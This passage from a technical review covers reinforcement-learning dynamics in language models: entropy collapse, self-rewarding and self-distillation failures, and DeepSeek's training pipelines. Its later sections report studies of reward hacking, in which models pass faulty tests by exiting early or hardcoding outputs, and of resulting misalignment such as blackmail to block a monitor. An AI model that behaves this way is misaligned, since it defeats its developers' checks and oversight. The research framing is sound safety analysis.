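The last step uses the fact that the mean of log p under the policy is −H. Entropy falls when the update mostly raises the logits of actions that were already likely. For plain policy gradient with a separate logit for each action, Δz_a is ηp_a A_a, where the advantage A_a is the action's reward minus the average reward. For natural policy gradient, Δz_a is ηA_a.

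The model with three answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90. If the first answer is correct, the formula gives a change in entropy of −0.08 for a policy-gradient step of size 1. If the second is correct, the change is +0.06, because the step moves probability from the first answer to the less likely second one. With further steps, entropy rises until the second answer begins to dominate, then falls towards zero.

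The formula therefore implies that entropy falls only if likely answers also tend to receive higher rewards. The kernel account of rising confidence depends on the same condition. Cui and colleagues checked this condition on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each complete answer as one action. The covariance stayed positive throughout the run, was larger on easy prompts, and followed the shape of the entropy loss.

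A few tokens contribute most of the covariance. At the first step, the average covariance was 0.003 over all tokens and 3.1 over the top 0.2 percent, so these top tokens contributed about twice the net total, and the other tokens partly offset them. Cui and colleagues therefore tried two remedies. Clip-Cov leaves a few randomly chosen high-covariance tokens out of each update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. For Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 45.8 percent with GRPO, 50.3 percent with Clip-Cov and 52.2 percent with KL-Cov. Entropy was also higher with both remedies, so these runs don't follow the curve fitted to ordinary runs.

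### Why narrowing continues

After an update narrows the policy, the narrowed policy generates the next batch of training data. If a model uses a rarer method to solve a problem with probability 0.1, that method appears in 57 percent of groups of eight answers. If the probability falls to 0.01, it appears in only 8 percent. Training on a group without the rarer method can reinforce only the common one, which makes the rarer method even less likely. In a labelled dataset, the rarer method would keep appearing at the same rate.

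Low entropy also slows learning. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that the norm of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy. Rewards can therefore do little to change a nearly certain policy, even to make it less certain.

They also sort updates by their effect on entropy. Rewarding a likely token lowers entropy, rewarding an unlikely one raises it, and penalties have the opposite effects. In the three-answer model, giving one unit of reward to the first answer changes entropy by −0.13, to the second by +0.19, and to the third by +0.24.

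Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trace the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantage and control entropy by reweighting those tokens. But in the exact averages for a single prompt, correct and wrong answers move entropy in the same direction, and correct answers account for a share of the change equal to the failure rate. If the first of the three answers is the correct one, the failure rate is 40 percent, so correct answers account for 40 percent of the fall in entropy. The dominance of positive-advantage tokens may therefore come from something the one-prompt model omits, such as repeated updates on the same samples.

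The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO also affects entropy. It stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by, say, 20 percent since sampling. A token at 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never can, so the limit mostly blocks rewards for unlikely tokens that would have raised entropy. The rule also limits decreases, which blocks penalties on unlikely tokens that would have lowered entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms both effects by removing one limit at a time. Part of the entropy loss in a typical run therefore comes from the algorithm rather than the reward.

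### Evidence against the law

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its value before training. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. This contradicts the idea that a model has to lose entropy to gain accuracy, but not the fitted curve, which Cui and colleagues proposed only for runs without entropy control.

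If the law held across benchmarks, entropy and accuracy would have a rank correlation of −1 on each one. Jin and colleagues measured −0.89 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, +0.63 on instruction following, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks. The law came closest to holding on coding, even though the models had trained only on mathematics.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training objectives on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The accuracy ranking did not match the entropy ranking. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy, 27.8 percent, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored 23.4 percent. They ran each method only once, and two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the accuracy ranking is noisy.

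The accuracy gap is harder to dismiss for GTPO, an objective that drove entropy close to zero within a quarter of the run. On MATH500, the smaller model scored 61.0 percent with GTPO and 63.8 percent with GRPO, while the larger model scored 71.0 percent with GTPO and 71.8 percent with GRPO.

The covariance formula did much better than the law. It gave the right direction of entropy change between successive checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 13 percent in the size of the change. Yu and colleagues calculated the covariance from logit changes that had already occurred, so the result confirms that the approximation is accurate over long stretches of training, but the formula did not forecast the entropy changes. The 44 cases exclude the one run that failed.

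### Token entropy and variety among solutions

Token entropy can be low even when a model can solve a problem in several ways. Suppose one model always uses the same method in a 200-token answer but picks between two equally likely wordings at 20 points. Its average token entropy is 20·ln 2/200, or 0.069 nats. Another model picks between two equally likely methods at a single token, and the rest of its 200-token answer is fixed by that choice. Its average token entropy is 0.0035 nats, a twentieth as much, although it uses two methods instead of one.

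Yu and colleagues split the entropy of complete answers into uncertainty about success, variety among failures and variety among successes. They then divide the successes with valid reasoning by method and by wording. Total entropy can fall because the model loses a way of solving the problem, but also because it makes fewer mistakes or settles on one wording. Token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones for every model they tested, so some of its usual decline comes from fewer failures.

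Yu and colleagues measured the variety of methods by having another model group correct answers by strategy, and people audited the groups. After training, the effective number of strategies was between 84 and 99.9 percent of the base model's. GTPO kept the least variety at both model sizes and had the lowest pass@64, at 85.6 and 89.6 percent, compared with 92.8 and 94.8 percent for the base models. The pass@k dispute is about this kind of loss, which barely shows up in single-attempt accuracy. The link between strategy variety and pass@64 is based on six models at one size and five at the other, and Yu and colleagues call it exploratory.

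### A run that failed within 400 steps

The failed run trained the 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov. The model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. (The paper's results table gives 72.8 percent for the step-3,600 checkpoint and does not explain the difference.) Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share with a boxed final answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent.

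The verifier checked only the boxed answer, so a response that ran out of space before giving one received no reward, however good its reasoning. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, 98 percent of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer, so every advantage in those groups is zero. Clip-Cov also stopped intervening, because it selects tokens using the product of their advantage and log-probability, each measured relative to its average, and that product is zero when all advantages are zero. Yu and colleagues report that most updates around the failure had no difference in rewards and no tokens for Clip-Cov to select.

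This is the vanishing gradient that Razin and colleagues' theorem predicts. It explains why the model did not recover, but not why the answers grew. With a single seed, it is also unclear whether Clip-Cov made the failure more likely.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's record of many runs, describes a similar limit. In one run, Clip-Cov gave an early gain, but response length later collapsed. Other runs improved while their entropy was low, and a run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy while its accuracy zigzagged. *What Broke & Why* recommends interpreting entropy only alongside validation accuracy.

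### Rewards from the model's own confidence or agreement

Some methods replace the answer check with a reward from the model itself. They reward confident answers, or sample several answers and reward those that match the most common one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that such rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, which helps only where its initial preferences are right. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method tested. The timing of this collapse depended more on the model than on the training settings, and the paper uses the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

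For confidence rewards, the covariance formula predicts the direction of entropy change without any measurements. If the reward is log p and training uses natural policy gradient, Δz equals η log p plus a constant. The covariance is then η times the variance of log p, which is never negative, so entropy must fall unless all answers are equally likely. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for three confidence rewards and tests them on Qwen base models. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, mostly because the models learned to follow the answer format, and then declined. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, became rarer. In some runs, gradients grew extremely large and answers suddenly became very short.

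In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) penalized length or total token entropy, so an answer that ended immediately would score best. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the length penalty at first raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 1 to 43 percent, while the share of answers cut off by the limit fell from 98 to 47 percent. With continued training the models collapsed, though those that started out better at mathematics generally collapsed later.

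Majority voting can fail in a more surprising way, with the model eventually giving the same answer to every problem. He and colleagues found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a solvable model. Each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and z is the logit of + and p its probability. With three votes per problem, the average update to z is proportional to

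F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which favours whichever answer is ahead. Now let N problems share a parameter that moves all their logits by an amount proportional to λ, the strength of the coupling. Then

dz_i/dt = η(F(z_i)/N + λ²·(average of F over all problems))

A problem's own parameters receive only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives signal from every problem. If half the problems favour + and half favour −, the average of F is zero and each problem sharpens separately. As long as the logits lie between −1.32 and 1.32, a small shared push towards + makes F larger where + is ahead and less negative where − is ahead. The average becomes positive, so the push grows exponentially until it flips the answers that favoured −.

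The push stops growing once the policy is confident on the problems, but that takes longer when N is large. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²N·ln(0.096/F(a)) exceeded about 2.6, where a is the initial size of the logits and 0.096 is the largest value of F. With λ = 0.1, chosen here for illustration, collapse begins above about 500 problems for a = 0.5 and about 4,500 for a = 1. In the simplest version of the model, problems that start with logits beyond 1.32 never collapse together.

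This theory accounts for the suddenness of the collapse, its dependence on the number of problems and the fall in accuracy despite a perfect reward. He et al. had already observed the dependence on dataset size, so it is not an independent prediction. Ding's test on a small Transformer is stronger evidence for the mechanism, because removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But forecasts from the network's initial kernel were no more accurate than always predicting collapse, partly because the kernel changed during training.

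### Self-distillation

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a reference solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews a measurement by Nicolicioiu and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, in which pass@1 rose from 71.9 to 73.4 percent while pass@16 fell from 83.6 to 78.5 percent. The self-distilled model had higher token entropy than one trained with GRPO but less variety among its solutions, so the two measures can point in opposite directions.

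Their review describes two causes. First, the teacher's solution is often one of the student's own correct attempts, and these mostly use the most common method, so common methods become even more common. Second, the training signal for a token is the logarithm of how much more likely the token becomes once the solution is known. It is high for tokens that follow from the solution and low for tokens such as "wait" and "maybe", which a teacher that already knows the answer does not need, so the student learns to skip deliberation that it still needs.

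In other failed runs, entropy rose instead of falling. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to use tools over several turns. The model's token entropy rose from 0.009 to 1.27 within 12 steps, and the reward later fell to zero. With GRPO alone, entropy stayed below 0.01.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives one reason entropy can rise. The student does not have access to the solution, so under forward KL it does best by matching the average of the teacher's distributions over all the solutions the teacher might have been given. Suppose two solutions are equally likely, and the teacher puts all its probability on a different next token for each. The teacher's entropy is zero in both cases, but the best student gives each token a probability of one half and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Monitoring only for falling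 entropy would miss this failure.

### Speed and sudden failure

The equations for a single prompt describe the shape of the entropy curve fairly well. Cui and colleagues measured a 73 percent loss of entropy by step 200 and 94 percent by step 800. An exponential decay that matched the first figure would have removed over 99 percent by step 800. In the one-prompt equations, the remaining error eventually falls more slowly, like 1/t for REINFORCE and 1/t² for GRPO with large groups. If entropy is roughly proportional to that error, curves of the form 1/(1 + ct) and 1/(1 + ct)², with c fitted to the figure at step 200, give losses of about 92 and 95 percent at step 800. This agreement is only suggestive, because averaging over prompts that the model learns at different speeds would also produce a slow tail. The equations also need a measured point to set the time scale.

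None of the theories predicted the failure of the Clip-Cov run. The entropy-reward law predicts the highest accuracy when entropy reaches zero and has no term for answer length. Singular learning theory allows abrupt changes, but only towards lower regret, whereas this run went from a good policy to a nearly useless one. The RL perceptron comes closest, since it can have both a good and a poor stable point for the same settings. But its poor stable point exists only when failures carry a penalty, and the failed run stayed near zero because most of its groups produced no reward or penalty.

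## What large training pipelines do that the theories leave out

Most of the theories so far describe one training stage with one source of reward, and the experiments that test them usually follow a single run. Developers of large models chain many stages, and the samples, tasks and rewards in one stage often come from models trained in earlier ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, has described two successive pipelines in enough detail to trace where model outputs enter.

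### From web text to a released model

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained separate specialists from one pretrained base model for six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search. Each specialist went through large-scale reinforcement learning and then generated training data for the final model. Training on these data brought the final model to slightly below the specialists' level, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. This last stage ran for thousands of steps and combined training on reasoning, tool use and human preferences.

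The next pipeline, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), keeps the specialists but combines them by on-policy distillation.

| Stage | Model outputs in the data | What selects or scores them | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on more than 32 trillion tokens | Machine-written web pages that get past the filter | A filter against auto-generated and templated text | The base model |
| Fine-tuning and then GRPO in each domain | Each specialist's own answers, during GRPO | Rules and tests, or the model itself as judge | More than ten specialists |
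| On-policy distillation | The student's own answers | The specialists, which grade every token | The final model |

DeepSeek says it filters machine-written text out of its web data because of the risk of model collapse. The collapse theorems assume that the share of real data is known, but here it depends on how much machine-written text the filter misses. Some of that text has also been through the kind of selection that the curation models describe, because people chose what to publish.

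Models also help write the tasks. DeepSeek used agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2 to turn GitHub issues into coding tasks with working tests, and to write questions for search training. For another set of tasks, an agent wrote the problem, a solution and the verifier that checks answers. A distribution map for this pipeline would have to describe how the prompts and the verifier, as well as the answers, depend on the model.

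The non-profit institute Ai2 released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of *Olmo 3* (2025). *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model: a reasoning model, a conversational model, and a model trained with reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the fine-tuning recipe uses 2.1 million examples, followed by 150,000 preference pairs. About 302,000 of the examples come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so a model from outside Ai2 also shapes the data.

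### Samples from an older copy

DeepSeek generates a large batch of answers, splits it into smaller batches and takes a gradient step on each. After the first step, the remaining answers come from an older copy of the model. The convergence argument for policy gradient requires fresh samples or a full correction for old ones. For a whole answer, the full correction multiplies the probability ratios of all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 percent less likely, the answer has become about 23,000 times less likely. With ratios this extreme, a few answers would dominate every update. GRPO therefore corrects each token separately and limits the correction. This reduces noise but ignores the change in how likely the model is to write the text before each token.

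DeepSeek also discards a wrong answer if the average log-probability of its tokens has fallen too far since sampling. It keeps correct answers however old they are. The squeezing effect is a reason to treat the two differently, because penalizing an already unlikely answer mostly raises the probability of the outputs that are currently most likely. DeepSeek reports that the rule stabilized some otherwise unstable runs, but gives no figures.

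The rule makes an answer's weight depend partly on how its probability has changed. Davis and Recht's analysis doesn't cover this, because it assumes that weights depend only on how many answers are correct and which ones. The run may therefore not be increasing any fixed objective. DeepSeek's GRPO already differed from the version in most of the theory because it subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so Mroueh's recursion and the arcsine objective do not describe it.

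DeepSeek's correction to the KL penalty is more exact. One of the estimates that Tang and Munos criticized raises a token's probability with weight r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. Suppose the reference model gives a token probability 0.1, the older copy of the model that sampled it gave 0.01, and the current model gives 0.001. The weight is then 99, although the current model almost never produces the token. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the current probability to the sampling probability, here 0.1, and differentiates the product. This restores the missing score-function term and reduces the weight to 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46. At each position, the gradient averaged over the older copy's samples then equals the true gradient of the KL divergence.

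Interruptions can also distort the samples. Suppose half of a model's answers take one hour to generate and half take ten, with a 10 percent chance of an interruption in any hour. Only 35 percent of the long attempts finish uninterrupted, compared with 90 percent of the short ones. A system that restarts interrupted answers from scratch therefore collects 72 percent short answers instead of 50 percent. The chance of finishing falls exponentially with length, so restarting reweights answers just as curation with a reward for brevity would. DeepSeek avoids this bias by saving every token as the model generates it and resuming from the saved text.

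### Differences between sampling and training software

Even without any delay, the software that generates answers can compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them. The difference matters most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 6 of 384 in most layers, plus one that every token shares. A small numerical difference can send a token through different subnetworks in training than in sampling, and the update then changes parameters that did not help produce the token. DeepSeek records which subnetworks each token used during sampling and reuses them during training, a step it describes as crucial for stable reinforcement learning.

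Another mismatch comes from top-p sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a cut-off of 0.9 drops the third and rescales the others to 0.67 and 0.33. The training software still computes 0.6 for the first token, so the ratio of its training probability to its sampling probability is 0.9 before any update. After 100 such tokens, an unchanged model appears to have become 38,000 times less likely to write the answer. The average of ∇log p over the samples is also no longer zero, so subtracting a constant from the reward changes the expected step.

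DeepSeek fixes this by dropping the same tokens when computing the training probabilities, which makes the ratio 1 again. The convergence theorems don't account for this truncation. Mei and colleagues' result requires the best answer to keep some probability, but truncated sampling can reduce that probability to exactly zero. If the third token is dropped and only that token leads to a correct answer, the model will never produce a correct answer during training.

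DeepSeek-V4's developers also sample with the subnetworks' weights rounded to four bits, for speed. Training computes probabilities with the same rounded weights, which removes a possible mismatch with sampling, but applies each update to a more precise copy. An update may leave a rounded weight unchanged or make it jump. Strictly speaking, the distribution map then has jumps, so it lacks the finite sensitivity that the fixed-point theorems require. The jumps may average out over billions of weights, but none of the theorems guarantees this.

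### Prompts chosen by success rate

If a run keeps choosing prompts by their current success rate p, the average reward on those prompts is no longer a fixed function of the model. A run that always trained on prompts with p near one half would have a flat reward curve however much the model improved.

The convergence argument still works with a different objective. If a prompt gets weight q(p), its average step is q(p)∇p, which is the gradient of a function H(p) with slope q(p). Filling each batch to a fixed size rescales all the steps equally, so training still increases the average of H. The argument fails if the weights use success rates measured many steps earlier. It also doesn't guarantee that prompts outside the chosen range will improve. Suppose q is 1 for p between 0.1 and 0.9 and zero elsewhere. If updates on other prompts push a prompt's success rate below 0.1, the objective has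 no gradient to raise it again.

DeepSeek kept only the general tool-use tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417. A task with a success rate of 1 percent passes this filter 63 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1 percent passes 10 percent of the time. The filter removes tasks that are impossible or have faulty answer checks. It also removes most of the tasks to which the base-model barrier applies, so progress on the remaining tasks is little evidence against the barrier.

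For search questions, the filter favoured hard ones. A checking agent kept a question only if the reference answer was correct and every answer from several differently configured models was wrong. DeepSeek does not report how this affected training. In Yang and colleagues' distillation runs, training only on failed problems lowered accuracy, but the effect might differ in reinforcement learning because the reward depends on the final answer.

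### Verifiers that move or can be fooled

For tasks whose answers a program can't check, developers usually train a separate reward model on human ratings. DeepSeek-V4's developers instead made the model its own judge. It scores answers against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The reward for a given answer therefore depends on θ, which breaks the assumption of a fixed J(θ). This setup also lacks the fixed verifier that keeps repeated training from drifting in Yi and colleagues' analysis.

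DeepSeek still uses a small, varied set of human annotations, which can serve as an anchor. Suppose each round moves the model halfway towards the judge's standard, and that standard is 5 percent human opinion and 95 percent the model's own opinion. The distance to the human standard then shrinks by 2.5 percent per round and takes about 27 rounds to halve. Without the human share, the distance would never shrink. This example assumes that the annotations apply to every task, but in practice the judge has to extend them to new tasks. DeepSeek reports that the scoring is highly robust but gives no measurements of the judge's errors.

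A verifier can stay fixed and still reward the wrong behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect and hinted in the instructions at ways to pass anyway, such as ending the program before the tests ran or returning the expected outputs for the known inputs. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO for 24 steps. By the end, the runs that learned to exploit the tests did so almost every time. These runs succeeded by the standard of the convergence theorems, which only concern the verifier's score. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version with the loopholes patched, but a developer can only patch loopholes that someone has found.

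### Long tasks and live environments

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on about 85,000 tasks that use tools, including live web search. The policy gradient estimate is still correct on average when a tool's replies are random, because the log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms for the model's tokens and terms for the environment's replies, and only the model's terms depend on θ. However, if the web changes during a run, the expected reward of a fixed policy changes too, so the objective J is no longer a fixed function of θ.

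Random environments can also fall outside Elliott and colleagues' theorem on stages of training. If a task can succeed only when a certain website is working, and the website works half the time, the best expected return is 0.5, but a successful episode earns 1, which is more than the theorem allows.

Long tasks make it harder to learn which action caused a failure. If each of 100 steps succeeds independently with probability 0.95, the whole task succeeds 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent if the probability is 0.99. The RL perceptron has the same steep dependence on the number of actions, but it leaves out mistakes that make every later step harder, such as deleting the wrong file.

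DeepSeek has two partial fixes, though neither stops the live web from changing. Its artificial environments keep their data in a fixed database, so the same action can give the same result each time. Its software also logs every command and result, and replays the saved results when an interrupted task resumes, so that a command with lasting effects does not run twice.

### Combining several objectives

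DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single stage because training on them one after another often causes forgetting. If the weights on the different rewards are fixed, their sum is still a fixed function, but Schaul and colleagues' equations show how tasks with shared parameters can suppress one another. For V4, DeepSeek replaced this stage entirely with distillation from the specialist models, which it says avoids the performance loss that mixed reinforcement learning often causes. None of the theories predicts which approach works better.

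The distillation loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences from the student to each specialist. For a single token, the best student under this loss gives each option a probability proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the specialists' probabilities. A specialist that gives an option a probability near zero can therefore pull the student's probability close to zero, even if other specialists favor that option. Suppose two equally weighted specialists can either refuse a request or comply, and one refuses with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.2. The best student refuses with probability 0.83, whereas a simple average would give 0.60.

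DeepSeek intends the student to learn mainly from the specialist relevant to the task. The student's behaviour then depends on which specialist counts as relevant, for example when a coding request raises a safety question. The student can pick up a specialist's exploits along with its skills.

### What a safety argument would need

A reward curve shows how well the sampled answers scored. To argue from training dynamics that a model is safe, a developer would also need to know what else the model might do during training, which of several equally rewarded behaviours become more common, and how the model then behaves in other situations.

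Rare behaviours are hard to rule out by sampling. If an auditor reads 10,000 answers and finds no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a run that draws a million answers would contain about 300 exploits for the verifier to reward. The audit also covers only the model that wrote those answers, and later versions of the model may produce exploits more often.

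Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of 5 percent and an honest solution with 2 percent. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else fails. Under plain policy gradient, with a separate logit for each of the three outcomes, the more likely of the two solutions gains probability faster. When their combined probability reaches 90 percent, the exploit is about 16 times as common as the honest solution. Swapping their starting probabilities would produce the same reward curve, but the honest solution would be about 16 times as common as the exploit.

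Implementation details can also favour some successful answers over others. DeepSeek-V3.2's GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a correct 1,000-token answer gets ten times the weight of a token in an equally rewarded 10,000-token answer. This could reinforce an exploit that ends the program early more strongly than a real solution, if the exploit is shorter. Tracking which successful answers became more likely could reveal the effect, but a reward curve would not.

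Knowing which behaviour training favoured is not enough to predict how it generalizes. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learn to exploit their training tasks can also misbehave elsewhere, and Jose and Stastny's experiments replicate this. Their misalignment score averaged eight measures from simulated conversations with the results of two further tests. In one test, the model could use blackmail to block a system for monitoring it. In the other, a trading assistant could frame a colleague for a violation. Scores rose as models learned to exploit their training tasks, but not in runs where they never learned to do so.

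In other runs, the training prompt included a statement that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case. These models also learned to exploit the tests, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never did. Equations that track only rewards and success rates cannot distinguish these runs from runs without the statement. A theory of the whole network might, because an update's effect on the network depends on the prompt as well as the answer.

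Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same benefit without changing the training prompt. They first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploiting tests as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this view when asked and defended it when challenged. Reinforcement learning nevertheless made it more misaligned than ordinary training did, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. A permutation test gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with that many runs. The model's stated beliefs therefore did not reliably predict the effect of later training. Synthetic documents did steer generalization when they linked exploiting tests to previously unrelated ethical views.

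These experiments are small and their prompts described the exploits, so they do not show how often such behaviour arises unprompted. The remedy may not work for every model. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from similar prompts in the models they tested.

Evidence on how well alignment training itself generalizes is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models have often affected them only in narrow settings. Lindsey also reports that a recent Claude model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to tell from a transcript why a model chose a rewarded action.

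Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that fixes can generalize when researchers can measure a failure in advance, but weaker evidence about failures no one has yet defined, which a safety argument would also have to cover.

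Simon and colleagues make the optimistic case that theory could eventually supply what is missing. They point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and that deep learning's practical success is recent compared with the decades most sciences took to mature. Partial theories already help to choose training settings for large models. They expect the open problems they list to be solvable within a decade, but their only question about reinforcement learning in that list is whether future solvable models will apply to it. They compare their approach to physics and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology, which they place furthest from physics. A safety argument needs conclusions at the level of psychology. They also accept that a theory of learning needs a theory of the data, and in reinforcement learning much of the data comes from the model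 that the theory is meant to explain.

*Returning to ARC* raises the more basic concern that very capable models might learn to game their training however developers set up the details, behaving well to earn reward while aiming at something else. If so, all approaches that rely on shaping generalization could fail together. The essay estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

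If such a model gives the same answers as a well-intentioned one on every training prompt, it earns the same rewards, and equations for answer probabilities cannot distinguish the two. A theory that includes the parameters, such as Elliott and colleagues', might distinguish them, but it would favour the simpler one.
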